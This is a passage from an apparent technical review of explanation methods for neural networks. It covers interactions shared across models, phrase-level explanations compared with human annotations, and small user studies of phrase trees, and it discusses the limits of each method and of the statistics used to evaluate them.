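AND part = v/2 + γ

OR part = v/2 − γ,

where v is the model's output and the search chooses γ separately for each mask. The older search handles one model at a time and minimises the total size of its effects. The new search handles all the models together and minimises

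Σ_S max_i |I_i(S)| + α · Σ_i Σ_S |I_i(S)|,

where I_i(S) is the effect of S in model i, and the sums include both AND and OR interactions. The first term counts each set once, at the strength it has in the model where it is strongest. Suppose that two models each need an effect of size 2 and could place it on either of two sets. If they choose the same set, the first term is 2. If they choose different sets, it is 4. The second term is 4α in both cases, so the search prefers the shared set. The second term is there to stop the search from adding many weaker, redundant interactions.

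Chen and colleagues also use a common γ component for all the models and limit how far each model's γ can differ from it. A small error term absorbs noise of up to 2% of the difference between a model's output on the full input and its output on the fully masked input.

They tested three pairs of models on inputs with 8 to 10 selected features:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-base and BERT-large |
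| Predicting the next word of a document | LLaMA and OPT-1.3B |
| Recognising handwritten threes | ResNet-20 and VGG-16 |

The joint search found more shared interactions than the older search. On one review sentence, the BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions, compared with 16 under the older search. In all three tasks, the models were more likely to share low-order interactions. The increase in sharing was larger for the BERT models than for LLaMA and OPT, whose lists were already similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at discarding incorrect interactions.

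The search was designed to produce higher overlap, so the higher overlap does not show that the models have more in common than the older search suggested. Raising α from 0 to 1 reduced the overlap between the two BERT models, although the models and sentences stayed the same, so at least part of the overlap comes from the search settings. The definition of a shared interaction is also lenient. It requires the effect to be strong in both models but not to have the same sign, so a pair of words could count as shared even if it raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other.

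The joint search is still useful for finding a short description that fits both models. To count as evidence that the models agree, it should find less overlap when the models share less. An experimenter could test this by shuffling the word labels of one model before the joint search, so that "boring" in one model lines up with "plot" in the other. Any overlap that remains comes from the search and from the preference for small sets. An experimenter could also extract the shared interactions from two models and test how many appear in a separate extraction from a third.

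### Sharing between language models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, made the broadest comparison of language models, using 15 open models, from BERT-large to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The prompts came from financial texts and from WikiText, a general collection. For each prompt, they randomly selected ten meaningful words as features and chose a next token that both models being compared ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared only if it appeared in both models' lists with the same sign.

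The models shared only 2 to 22 of their 80 interactions per prediction, so most interactions were specific to one model. Sharing two is close to chance. Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions, so two random lists of 80 would share about three, and about half of those would have the same sign. The expected overlap would be higher if the random lists matched the models' lists by interaction order.

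Lou and colleagues put more weight on strength than on number. Shared interactions were stronger on average, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the chosen token. To measure their contribution, they add up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately and calculate

κ = |shared sum| / (|shared sum| + |non-shared sum|),

averaged over prompts. Among the more advanced models, κ was 61% to 77%, including pairs from different model families. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues describe the advanced models as getting more than two-thirds of their scores from shared interactions, which is not true at the lower end of that range.

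κ also hides effects that cancel. Suppose that the shared interactions add up to 3 and the non-shared ones consist of +10 and −9. The non-shared sum is 1, so κ is 3/4. By total strength, however, the non-shared interactions account for 19 of 22 units if all the shared effects are positive. Lou and colleagues regard strong cancellation as a sign of noise. But effects that cancel on the full prompt may not cancel on masked ones, as with the short list for "not very good".

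Part of the agreement may come from the design, because choosing a token that both models rank highly selects predictions on which they already agree. The effects were also learned by following Chen and colleagues' procedure, so the extraction method may produce some of the shared interactions. Some of the models are related to each other. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is built on a LLaMA model. A common base model cannot explain the agreement in every pair, since κ was also high between different families, but those families may have trained on much of the same public text.

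Zhang and colleagues compared the language models Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in the same way, as well as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Single words and pairs had the highest proportion of shared effects. They draw no strong conclusions about interactions of eight to ten words because they found so few. Lou and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the prediction of one token, and did not test larger or closed models because each list requires running the model on so many masked inputs.

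### Networks trained on different data

An experiment with image networks rules out one of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into two halves with no images in common. They trained one VGG-16 network on each half and counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if it was also salient with the same sign in the second.

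Measured by strength, 42.7% of the positive interaction effects and 31.6% of the negative ones were generalizable, so more than half did not recur in a second network with the same architecture, trained for the same task on the same kind of images. This is much lower than the overlap of up to 0.96 for handwritten threes, although the task is harder and the two measures differ.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share for each order, which is closer to an order-matched comparison than any other result in these four papers. It was above 70% for single patches and 32.75% for sets of six. The lower figure may be better evidence of a common pattern, although they emphasise the high figure for small sets. With ten patches, there are only ten possible single-patch interactions, and two networks could easily share most of them by chance. There are 210 possible sets of six. Even if 20 of them were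 salient in the second network, a random set from the first network would match one of them only about 10% of the time, and less often once the signs had to agree. A share of 32.75% would be well above that, though the comparison is rough because this share is weighted by strength.

Early in training, after 8 passes through the data, the effects were concentrated in single patches and pairs. Larger sets grew stronger later, when the network was overfitting (fitting peculiarities of its training images). This is consistent with the finding that larger sets recur less often in the other network, and it suggests that a list of interactions from a heavily trained network will include more that are specific to that network.

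### The same outputs from different computations

Even perfect overlap in interactions would not show that two networks work the same way inside. Two networks that give the same output on every masked version of a photograph have identical dividends, even if one detects an eye and a nose separately and multiplies the results while the other compares the whole face with memorised examples.

This also weakens the argument from recurrence to learned concepts. If two networks have similar outputs on masked inputs, any fixed formula applied to those outputs will give similar results for both. Their Fourier coefficients will be similar, and so will their dividends, even though the two descriptions can attribute the same behaviour to different sets of features. Recurrence is therefore good evidence that the interactions are not random noise, but it gives no reason to prefer AND interactions over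 another exact description. It would help to know how closely the two networks' masked outputs agree, since their correlation might already contain most of the information in the overlap score.

Similar outputs can also have causes unrelated to the task. For instance, two language models may respond similarly to whatever replaces a masked word, and this response would enter every dividend.

Zhang and colleagues take recurrence as evidence that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, which they say do not transfer between networks in the same way. But interactions describe the result of a network's computation rather than its parts, so networks that compute the same function with different neurons would share interactions but not neurons. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their explanation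 is "not fully equivalent to the true function" that the network models.

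## Comparing explanations with human annotations

Human annotations provide a reference independent of any network. People label the same texts the model processes, and researchers score an explanation by how well it agrees with the labels. In sentiment analysis, people rate how positive or negative each phrase is, and researchers compute the correlation between these ratings and the explanation's phrase scores. For tasks with two texts, people link phrases in one text to phrases in the other, and researchers measure how highly the explanation ranks those links.

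### Sentiment ratings

Jin and colleagues compared their phrase scores with human sentiment ratings from SST-2, which has a rating for every phrase in a sentence's parse tree. They did not train their models on these ratings. For single words, they instead compared the scores with a linear model that gives each word one fixed weight and adds the weights up. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

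| Method | Phrases against people, BERT | Phrases against people, LSTM | Words against linear model, BERT | Words against linear model, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Direct Feed | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Plain removal | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
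| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

GradSHAP uses the model's gradients to estimate Shapley values for single words. Direct Feed runs the model on a phrase alone and takes the output as the phrase's score.

SOC agreed best with people on BERT, but on the LSTM it was within 0.01 of both SCD and Direct Feed. GradSHAP matched SCD on BERT even though it is additive, meaning that it scores a phrase by summing its words' scores. The test therefore seems to depend little on how a method handles combinations of words. Most phrases in film reviews probably contain no negation, so a sum predicts their sentiment fairly well. The test would be more revealing if it used only phrases such as "not very good", whose human ratings are far from the sum of their words' ratings.

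The comparison with the linear model favours methods that ignore context, because the linear model gives "good" the same weight in every sentence. On Yelp reviews, Jin and colleagues tried a version of their method that averages over sentences from the dataset instead of text from a language model. Its scores correlated better with the linear weights than SOC's did (0.73 against 0.70 for BERT, and 0.91 against 0.77 for the LSTM). We would expect this if the test mainly measures how well a method captures a word's average role in the data.

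Jin and colleagues averaged each word's and phrase's scores over the 2,210 test sentences of SST-2 to reduce the effect of context. For BERT, contextual decomposition rose from 0.23 to 0.36 on words and from 0.31 to 0.38 on phrases, while SOC remained much higher at 0.63 and 0.67. Varying contexts therefore explain only part of the gap. The check is weaker for phrases because a long phrase may occur only once, leaving nothing to average.

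The linear model is also a different model from BERT and cannot represent negation. Where BERT handles a negated word correctly, a faithful explanation of BERT should disagree with the linear weights.

Jin and colleagues chose the number of samples and the number of neighbouring words to balance speed against performance, which they measured by these same correlations. SOC's lead on BERT is large enough that this tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, but a new set of rated phrases would give a cleaner comparison.

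### A model that misreads "not bad"

High agreement with human annotations does not make an explanation faithful. Suppose a model handles most phrases as people do but treats "not bad" as strongly negative. An explanation that scores the phrase as positive would match human annotations but misrepresent the model.

| Phrase | Human rating | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
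| not good | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | 1 | −3 |

A faithful explanation gives the numbers in the right-hand column, which have a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. But a developer needs to find the disagreement about "not bad".

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people do not know how the model reached its answer and so cannot tell whether an explanation of it is accurate.

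Jin and colleagues created a case of such a misreading by training an LSTM on the usual sentences plus single words with reversed labels, so that "good" on its own counted as negative. The new model classified sentences as accurately as the original. Direct Feed's correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.38 for words and from 0.56 to 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

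They present this as a weakness of Direct Feed, which relies on the model behaving reasonably on fragments unlike its normal inputs. But Direct Feed accurately described how this model treats isolated words, while SOC accurately described the effect of a word inside a sentence. SOC is the better choice for explaining a prediction on a full sentence because it measures that effect, and its higher agreement with people is not further evidence for it. HEDGE would probably have the same problem as Direct Feed, since it also scores a span by running the model on that span alone.

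Low agreement can still indicate a bad explanation when the model is accurate. BERT classified 92% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, so it probably treats most sentiment phrases roughly as people do. Unusual readings by BERT are therefore hard to accept as the reason for contextual decomposition's correlation of 0.31, particularly since SOC reached 0.66 on the same model. On TACRED, a dataset about relations such as whether two people are siblings, contextual decomposition's word scores for BERT correlated at only 0.005 with the linear weights, against 0.80 for SOC. Contextual decomposition was designed for LSTMs, and these results suggest that its rules do not transfer well to BERT.

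### Links between phrases

Sentiment ratings describe one phrase at a time, so they cannot show whether an explanation connects the right phrases. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduces SpanEx, a dataset of human annotations of these connections. It has 3,865 examples from SNLI, where a hypothesis may follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither, and 3,206 from FEVER, where evidence may support a claim, refute it or leave it open.

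Annotators linked a span in one text to a span in the other and labelled the pair as synonyms, antonyms, or a broader and a narrower term. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", and label both pairs as antonyms. They then marked the smallest spans that still had the same relation, here "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". Software added links between identical words and recorded the unlinked spans.

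Three professional annotators worked on every example. They knew the correct label in advance, and the rules for their links depended on it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym link, and no other label could have one. For entailment, synonyms and broader terms had to cover every word of the hypothesis. Ray Choudhury and colleagues sent back annotations that broke the rules. The links therefore record how people justify a correct answer they already know, which may differ from how they would have reached it. They are also a poor reference for examples the model gets wrong.

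The annotators often chose different span boundaries. In SNLI, all three marked exactly the same two spans for only 24% of the links between larger spans. The figure rises to 65% if spans count as matching when they share a word. An explanation can therefore score lower for including an extra word such as "are", even if one of the annotators also included it. When all three chose the same spans, they usually agreed on the type of link.

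### Whether models use the annotated links

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the human links by deletion on six BERT and RoBERTa models. They removed the linked spans and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted label. People had not ranked their links, so all the links of a type had to go at once. To allow for the different amounts of text removed, the researchers divided each fall by the number of words. They compared the results with two baselines:

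- **Random Phrase** takes a random span from each text.
- **Part Phrase** keeps one span that a person marked and pairs it with a random span from the other text.

Both baselines matched the human spans in number and length. For each label, the experiment covered the links that should matter most, such as antonyms for a contradiction.

For every label in both datasets, removing the relevant links in small spans lowered the probability more than removing random phrases. The relevant links also had a larger effect than Part Phrase in every case except entailment in SNLI, and a larger effect than the other types of human links in four of six cases. However, small spans average between 1.1 and 1.4 words, so these results are mostly about single words.

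Results for larger spans followed a similar pattern for contradictions and neutral examples in SNLI, but on FEVER the baselines mostly scored higher than the relevant human links. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the FEVER spans contain too many unnecessary words. The larger antonym spans average 6.5 words in FEVER and 4.4 in SNLI.

Dividing by the number of words also makes larger spans look worse. Suppose removing "women" and "men" lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing "two women" and "two men" has the same effect. The fall per word is 0.30 for the smaller spans and 0.15 for the larger ones, although both removals take away the same contradiction. Large and small spans are therefore hard to compare on this measure, but comparisons with the length-matched baselines remain fair.

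Beating Part Phrase shows that the words in both texts matter, but not that they interact. For example, removing "women" might lower the probability by 0.2, removing "men" by 0.3, and removing both by 0.5. The pair would do well in this test even though the two words don't interact. A test for interaction would have to subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect, as the interaction formulas in HEDGE and the Harsanyi dividend do.

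Ray Choudhury and colleagues also found that links marked by all three annotators influenced the models more than links marked by one or two. They infer that the models share people's inductive biases. Obvious word pairs such as "men" and "women" could explain part of this result, since they are easy for annotators to agree on and are also likely to be common in the training data.

The two versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters relied least on the relevant links when FEVER evidence refuted a claim or was insufficient. They scored 86.2% and 87.2% on the full FEVER test set but 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated examples, where the other models all scored above 81%. A faithful explanation of these two models should agree less with the human links. If an explanation method's links matched the human links equally well for all six models, that would be a reason to distrust the method.

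### Words, word pairs and phrase pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* compares three forms of explanation on SNLI and FEVER. One scores single words, another scores pairs of words with one from each text, and the third scores pairs of phrases. The researchers built each form from three base methods: Shapley values, the network's attention weights and Integrated Gradients. With two models, BERT and BART (which also has a component for generating text), this gives 12 comparisons.

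The phrase pairs come from a procedure that Ray Choudhury and colleagues introduced:

1. Score every pair of words across the two texts.
2. Treat the words as points in a graph and the scores as the strengths of the connections between them.
3. Use the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in social networks, to find groups of strongly connected words.
4. Join neighbouring words in each group into phrases, and pair the phrases from one text with those from the other.
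5. Average the word-pair scores to get a score for the phrase pair.

These phrase pairs can connect a phrase in the premise to one in the hypothesis, which the nodes of a phrase tree cannot do. Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein worked on both the phrase-pair procedure and the comparison, so the comparison is not an independent test of the method.

The faithfulness tests limited each form of explanation to the number of distinct words in the top three phrase pairs. On comprehensiveness, single words were best in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. On sufficiency, phrase pairs were best in seven and single words in three.

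The paper's sufficiency formula gives 1 when the remaining words preserve the prediction, so higher scores should be better, but according to the chart captions, lower scores are better. The count of seven wins on sufficiency is right only if the researchers plotted the opposite of their formula or counted higher scores as wins.

Average precision measures how well an explanation agrees with the human annotations. It is higher when the explanation ranks the words that people marked above the rest. If people marked "women" and "men", and the explanation ranks "women" first, "two" second and "men" third, the precision is 1 at "women" and 2/3 at "men", which averages to 0.83. The table gives the agreement on words as a percentage, with the range over the three base methods.

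| Dataset and model | Single words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs | Random words | Random phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 70.7–77.6 | 73.2–79.6 | 75.6–78.3 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SNLI, BART | 65.7–73.7 | 75.9–86.1 | 76.3–82.8 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| FEVER, BERT | 56.9–61.1 | 66.9–70.5 | 67.0–72.2 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| FEVER, BART | 52.2–59.4 | 63.4–71.0 | 65.3–70.2 | 60.9 | 69.5 |

Phrase pairs agreed with human annotations better than single words did in all 12 comparisons. On FEVER, however, random phrase pairs also beat every single-word explanation, and the real phrase pairs beat the random ones in only three of six cases. Most of the advantage on FEVER therefore comes from using pairs of phrases, so a method can get it without any information about the model. Single words beat random words in only two of the 12 comparisons.

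The human annotations used for comparison also differ by form of explanation. For SNLI, the single-word annotations come from e-SNLI and the pair annotations come from SpanEx. FEVER had no single-word annotations, so the researchers extracted words from the annotated pairs. Some of the differences between forms of explanation on SNLI may therefore come from the annotations.

Phrase pairs did better on a stricter measure that requires the correct link as well as the correct words, beating random phrase pairs in 11 of 12 comparisons. The highest score was 57.4%, for attention-based phrase pairs on SNLI with BERT, compared with 33.8% for random ones. This is better evidence that the procedure finds connections that people recognise. Scores were much lower on FEVER, where none exceeded 28.2%.

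**Complexity.** The framework measures how concentrated an explanation's scores are. If Pᵢ is an item's share of the total absolute score, the complexity is −Σ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ), and lower is simpler. Four equally important items give 1.39. If one item has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the result is 0.17. Single words and phrase pairs had similar complexity, and both were simpler than word pairs. The researchers suggest that they may be easier to understand, but the formula counts a pair of ten-word phrases as one item, just like a single word. It therefore measures how much the top items stand out, not how long they take to read. (Phrase pairs also helped other models predict the original model's output, which is a more direct test of usefulness.)

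### Are readable phrases unfaithful?

These results support the common objection that phrase explanations are readable because they leave out or distort what the model does. Phrase pairs matched human annotations better than single words, but they never had the highest comprehensiveness. The framework's researchers describe this as a trade-off and warn that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users.

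Part of the gap comes from requiring all explanations to use the same number of words. "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" again serve as an example, with a limit of four words. A phrase explanation might select "two women" and "two men", while a word explanation can select "women", "men", "running" and "walking". Masking the phrases leaves "running" and "walking", so the texts still contradict each other and the label may not change. Masking the four separate words removes both contradictions. The phrase explanation gets a lower score, even though it found a real reason for the prediction, because two of its four words are "two".

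Critics can reply that those extra words make the explanation inaccurate. Someone who is shown "two women" cannot tell that the number is irrelevant, a problem the single-word explanation does not have. Including "two" makes the phrase unfaithful if highlighting means that every word matters, but the explanation can be faithful if highlighting means only that the phrase as a whole matters. The intended meaning is rarely stated, and a reader could reasonably assume that every word matters.

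Unnecessary words cannot explain all the evidence against phrase pairs. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested their own procedure using attention weights, the random baselines did much better on comprehensiveness. Random phrases contain unnecessary words too, so the procedure must have missed some of the words the models depended on. In the later comparison, however, phrase pairs always beat the random baseline on the same property. The results may conflict because the earlier test measured changes in probability and the later one counted label changes, but neither paper resolves the conflict.

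Phrase pairs won most often on sufficiency, which measures whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction. This could mean that the phrases contain much of what the model uses. But the model may also handle any continuous phrase surrounded by masks better than the same number of scattered words, because the phrase is closer to ordinary text. On FEVER, phrase pairs struggled to beat random phrase pairs on sufficiency, which fits the second explanation.

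The trade-off is also less regular than the averages suggest. The framework's researchers report that explanations based on Shapley values did well on comprehensiveness but worst on agreement about links. For phrase pairs, this holds only for BERT. With BART, Integrated Gradients had the lowest link agreement on both datasets, and Shapley values had the highest on FEVER. Attention-based phrase pairs were among the better ones on comprehensiveness and had the highest link agreement for BERT on both datasets, so an explanation can do relatively well on both.

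A simple experiment could test whether phrases score low on comprehensiveness because they contain unnecessary words or because the method chose the wrong phrases. An experimenter would cut each phrase down to its most important word and replace the removed words with words from the next phrases in the ranking. If comprehensiveness then matched that of single words, the method had found the right phrases and the extra words had caused the gap. If it stayed low, the method had chosen the wrong phrases. Running the insertion test on both versions would also show whether the model needs the removed words.

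So far, deletion tests with two fairly small models support the objection to phrase pairs from the Louvain procedure. This result doesn't necessarily extend to phrase trees, because the comparison included neither SOC nor HEDGE. Grouping adjacent words also doesn't always lower a deletion score. Ju and colleagues' groups of adjacent words beat single words, although their test favoured the method.

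*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes several ways to reduce the tension, including combining different forms of explanation, using human feedback and drawing on the model's internal workings. Human feedback is the riskiest of these because it can raise agreement without making the explanation more accurate. A developer who used it would need to check that the explanations still reveal known mistakes in models, such as the LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained on reversed word labels.

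## Experiments with people shown phrase hierarchies

The people who supplied these ratings and links never saw an explanation, so their annotations cannot show whether a phrase tree is useful. Testing that requires showing people explanations and giving them a task. The papers that introduced ACD, SOC and HEDGE each report one such study.

| | ACD | SOC | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 graduate students | number not reported | 9 crowd workers |
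| Task | choose the more accurate model; rank explanations by trust | rank explanations by trust | guess the model's prediction |
| What people saw | tree with scores | tree with scores | one phrase of up to five words, plus the review |
| Inputs | SST, MNIST, ImageNet | SST-2, TACRED | IMDB |

All three teams were testing their own methods, and in each study one of those methods did best overall.

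### Choosing the more accurate model

Singh and colleagues recruited students at their university who had taken a class in machine learning. Each question was about two models, A and B, one of which was the normal model and the other a copy with some of its weights shuffled. On film reviews, shuffling 25% of the weights lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. On ImageNet photographs, shuffling 0.8% lowered it from 42.8% to 32.3%.

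A question worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose two inputs on which the models disagreed strongly. Only A was right about one of them and only B was right about the other, so students could not simply pick the model that got the answers right.
2. The student saw an explanation of each model's prediction for each input, four in all, from a single explanation method.
3. The student wrote down which model was probably more accurate in general.

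Each student answered three questions per dataset for each of four methods, which makes 36 answers. The methods were ACD, contextual decomposition (CD) without a tree, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

On film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead was statistically significant over Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not over CD. On handwritten digits, the four methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, students did better than chance only with ACD, and the p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15. Those p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, and two-sided tests would give about 0.14 to 0.30.

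Each percentage comes from only 33 answers. Guessing between two options would get 22 or more of them right about 4% of the time, so students had to get about two-thirds right to rule out guessing. The 33 answers also cover just three pairs of inputs, so one pair that happened to suit ACD would affect eleven answers. Using the same pairs for all four methods makes the comparison fairer, but a student who worked out the answer from one method's pictures could reuse it for the next, which would hide real differences between methods.

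An important strength of the task is that an explanation that ignores the model cannot help. A fixed list of sentiment words would produce identical pictures for A and B, so students would have to guess. A method can do well only if it produces different pictures for the two models and people recognise one picture as more sensible.

That second step assumes that a model is more accurate if its phrase scores match how people read the phrases. This probably holds when the alternative is a model with shuffled weights, which are likely to produce erratic scores. It would fail for a model that had learned a sensible-looking shortcut. A developer with labelled examples would not need the explanations, because they could measure both models' accuracy on those examples directly.

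Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) describe the experiment again in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, as evidence that ACD helps people reason about accuracy. They repeat the ImageNet result without its p-values. They also write that the weakened models kept the same predicted label, which is hard to reconcile with the original design. Film reviews have only two labels, so if one model is right about a review and the other wrong, their labels must differ.

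### Ranking explanations by trust

In the other half of the survey, each student made nine rankings. For each one, they saw four explanations of a single prediction, one from each method, and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. Singh and colleagues report the ranks with 4 as the best, so random ranking would average 2.5. ACD averaged 3.5 on ImageNet, so the other three methods averaged about 2.2. Its lead over every other method was significant on film reviews and ImageNet, with p-values below 0.005. On digits, only its lead over occlusion was significant.

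On film reviews, adding a tree to CD made students trust the model more but did not clearly help them pick the better model. The tree may have helped a little, since with 33 answers per method the experiment could detect only a large effect. But the results are what we would expect if a tree is more persuasive than informative.

The ranking task cannot test whether the extra trust was deserved, because more trust was always appropriate. Singh and colleagues told students that they were now seeing results "only from the good model", and used only correct predictions. They had a weakened copy of each model and could have asked about that too.

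What matters is whether an explanation helps people to trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Tree A | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Tree B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Tree A would rank first based on correct predictions alone, but it raises trust in wrong predictions just as much, so Tree B is far more useful. Rankings also cannot show whether any of the explanations increased trust, because students always saw the prediction with an explanation.

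In an example from Chen and colleagues, an LSTM labelled a negative review as positive. HEDGE's tree scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive. ACD's tree for the same prediction gave the two words the opposite signs. Chen and colleagues call ACD's signs incorrect, apparently because they contradict the words' ordinary meanings. But the LSTM had misclassified the review, so ordinary meanings are a poor guide to what it did. Someone shown only HEDGE's tree could easily be persuaded by its neat explanation of the mistake and would have no way to check it.

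Jin and colleagues used the same ranking task to evaluate SOC and SCD. They do not report how many people took part or how many predictions each person judged. On SST-2, people ranked SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP explanations of BERT's predictions. SOC had the best average rank, ahead of ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). On TACRED, the relation dataset, people ranked SOC, SCD, CD and Direct Feed explanations of an LSTM's predictions. SCD had the best average rank, ahead of CD and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶ for both). Jin and colleagues report no significant difference between SOC and SCD on either dataset.

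A tiny p-value can come from a small difference, so the size of the difference is hard to judge when the number of rankings is unknown. With four explanations to rank, a p-value of 10⁻⁶ could come from about 80 independent rankings in which one method led another by a full place on average, or from about 1,300 with an average lead of a quarter of a place. If each person ranked explanations for many predictions, the rankings would not be independent, and a test that treated them as independent would give p-values that are too small.

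SOC's success on SST-2 fits its high agreement with human sentiment ratings, since people are likely to trust a model more when its explanation seems to match their own reading of the phrases. GradSHAP's result is harder to explain this way, because it agreed with the ratings much better than ACD did, yet its smaller p-value suggests that it lost to SOC by more than ACD did. GradSHAP is additive, so its trees cannot show a negation reversing a positive phrase. People may notice that kind of error much more than small errors in many ordinary phrases, even though the small errors would affect a correlation more.

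For TACRED, Jin and colleagues explained only correct predictions, so those rankings have the same weakness as the ACD survey.

### Guessing the prediction from one phrase

Chen and colleagues hired nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess a model's predictions on 100 film reviews from IMDB. For each review, workers saw the word or phrase that an explanation method scored highest. They used it to guess whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", or chose "N/A" if they could not tell. The coherence score is the share of answers that matched the model's prediction, so "N/A" counts as a miss.

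| Method | Coherence score, LSTM |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

L-Shapley, C-Shapley and KernelSHAP are faster ways to approximate Shapley values. HEDGE leads LIME by four reviews in a hundred. If each score comes from 100 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so the lead could easily be due to chance. HEDGE's lead over ACD is almost four times its standard error and is probably real.

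The task mostly measures whether workers can infer the predicted label from a phrase. Suppose a review praises a "great cast" and complains about a "dull plot". If the model predicts "negative", a method that looks for supporting phrases will show "dull plot", and the worker will guess correctly without learning why the complaint outweighed the praise or whether the model used either phrase. A program that looked up the prediction and displayed any word from the review with the matching sentiment would score close to 1 without any information about how the model reached its answer.

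HEDGE is especially well suited to this task because it scores each span alone, so the model would classify its top phrase the same way as the whole review. Leave-one-out selects the word whose removal changes the prediction most. That may be a neutral-sounding word such as "not" or "but", which could be an accurate explanation and still give the worker no help.

The workers could also see the full review, with the competing explanations listed underneath. Anyone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would match the model exactly as often as the model is right. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of each model alongside the workers' scores with HEDGE:

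| Model | Model's accuracy | Coherence score with HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| CNN | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.97 | 0.75 |

If these accuracies hold for the 100 reviews, a careful reader with no explanation would score 0.97 on BERT, compared with the 0.75 that workers achieved with HEDGE. For the LSTM, HEDGE would add only 0.02 to such a reader's score. The workers did respond to the explanations, because their scores varied widely between methods. But the study had no group that saw only the reviews, so it cannot show that any explanation helped.

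Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's low score may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A simpler possibility is that five words are too few. If BERT relies more on context, as they inferred from their cohesion scores, the reasons for its predictions may not fit into one short phrase. The five-word limit would then make the explanation worse without making BERT harder to understand.

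### Separating the tree from the phrase scores

HEDGE's workers never saw a tree, so their answers don't show whether hierarchies help people. Their answers are also weak evidence about ACD as its inventors intended it. ACD came second to last when workers saw only its top phrase, but students in the earlier survey saw how its phrases combined. The five-word limit also rules out some of the phrases that make a tree informative. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an LSTM wrongly labelled a review as positive. ACD's tree gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary", which is nine words long as the model counts them. The score became positive only where the tree joined the two phrases.

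Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between the two phrases. A tree might help in cases like this, since a short list of top phrases would not show where the mistake arose. But the researchers made this diagnosis themselves, and none of the three studies asked participants to make one.

The comparison of ACD with CD comes closest to testing the effect of the tree, because both use contextual decomposition. But ACD's display adds both scores for selected groups of words or pixels and a view of how those groups fit together. In the image questions, some explanations also had an extra row of patches. Students may have preferred ACD because it gave them more information, or because they could guess which method the researchers had invented.

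Jin and colleagues' SST-2 study displayed all four methods' phrase scores on the same grammatical parse trees, so the rankings reflect differences in the scores alone. SOC's top ranking therefore supports its scores but does not show whether people need the tree. On TACRED, a clustering procedure built the trees, so both the scores and the structure could vary between methods.

To separate these effects, an experimenter could show different groups of people:

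- word scores only;
- phrase scores in a plain list, without a tree;
- those phrases and scores arranged in the tree;
- a tree of random phrases, scored by the same method.

Comparing the plain list with the word scores would measure the benefit of scoring phrases, and comparing the tree with the plain list would measure the benefit of arranging them in a tree. The random tree would show whether the method's choice of phrases matters or whether people simply like diagrams with several levels.

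No study from 2023 to 2026 seems to have shown people a complete phrase tree and measured what they could do with it, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. A related method for images is xAiTrees, which Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, also evaluated with people. It works as follows:

1. Merge the pixels of an image into larger and larger regions, guided either by visible edges or by pixel scores from an attribution method.
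2. Hide each sufficiently large region and record how the model's output changes.
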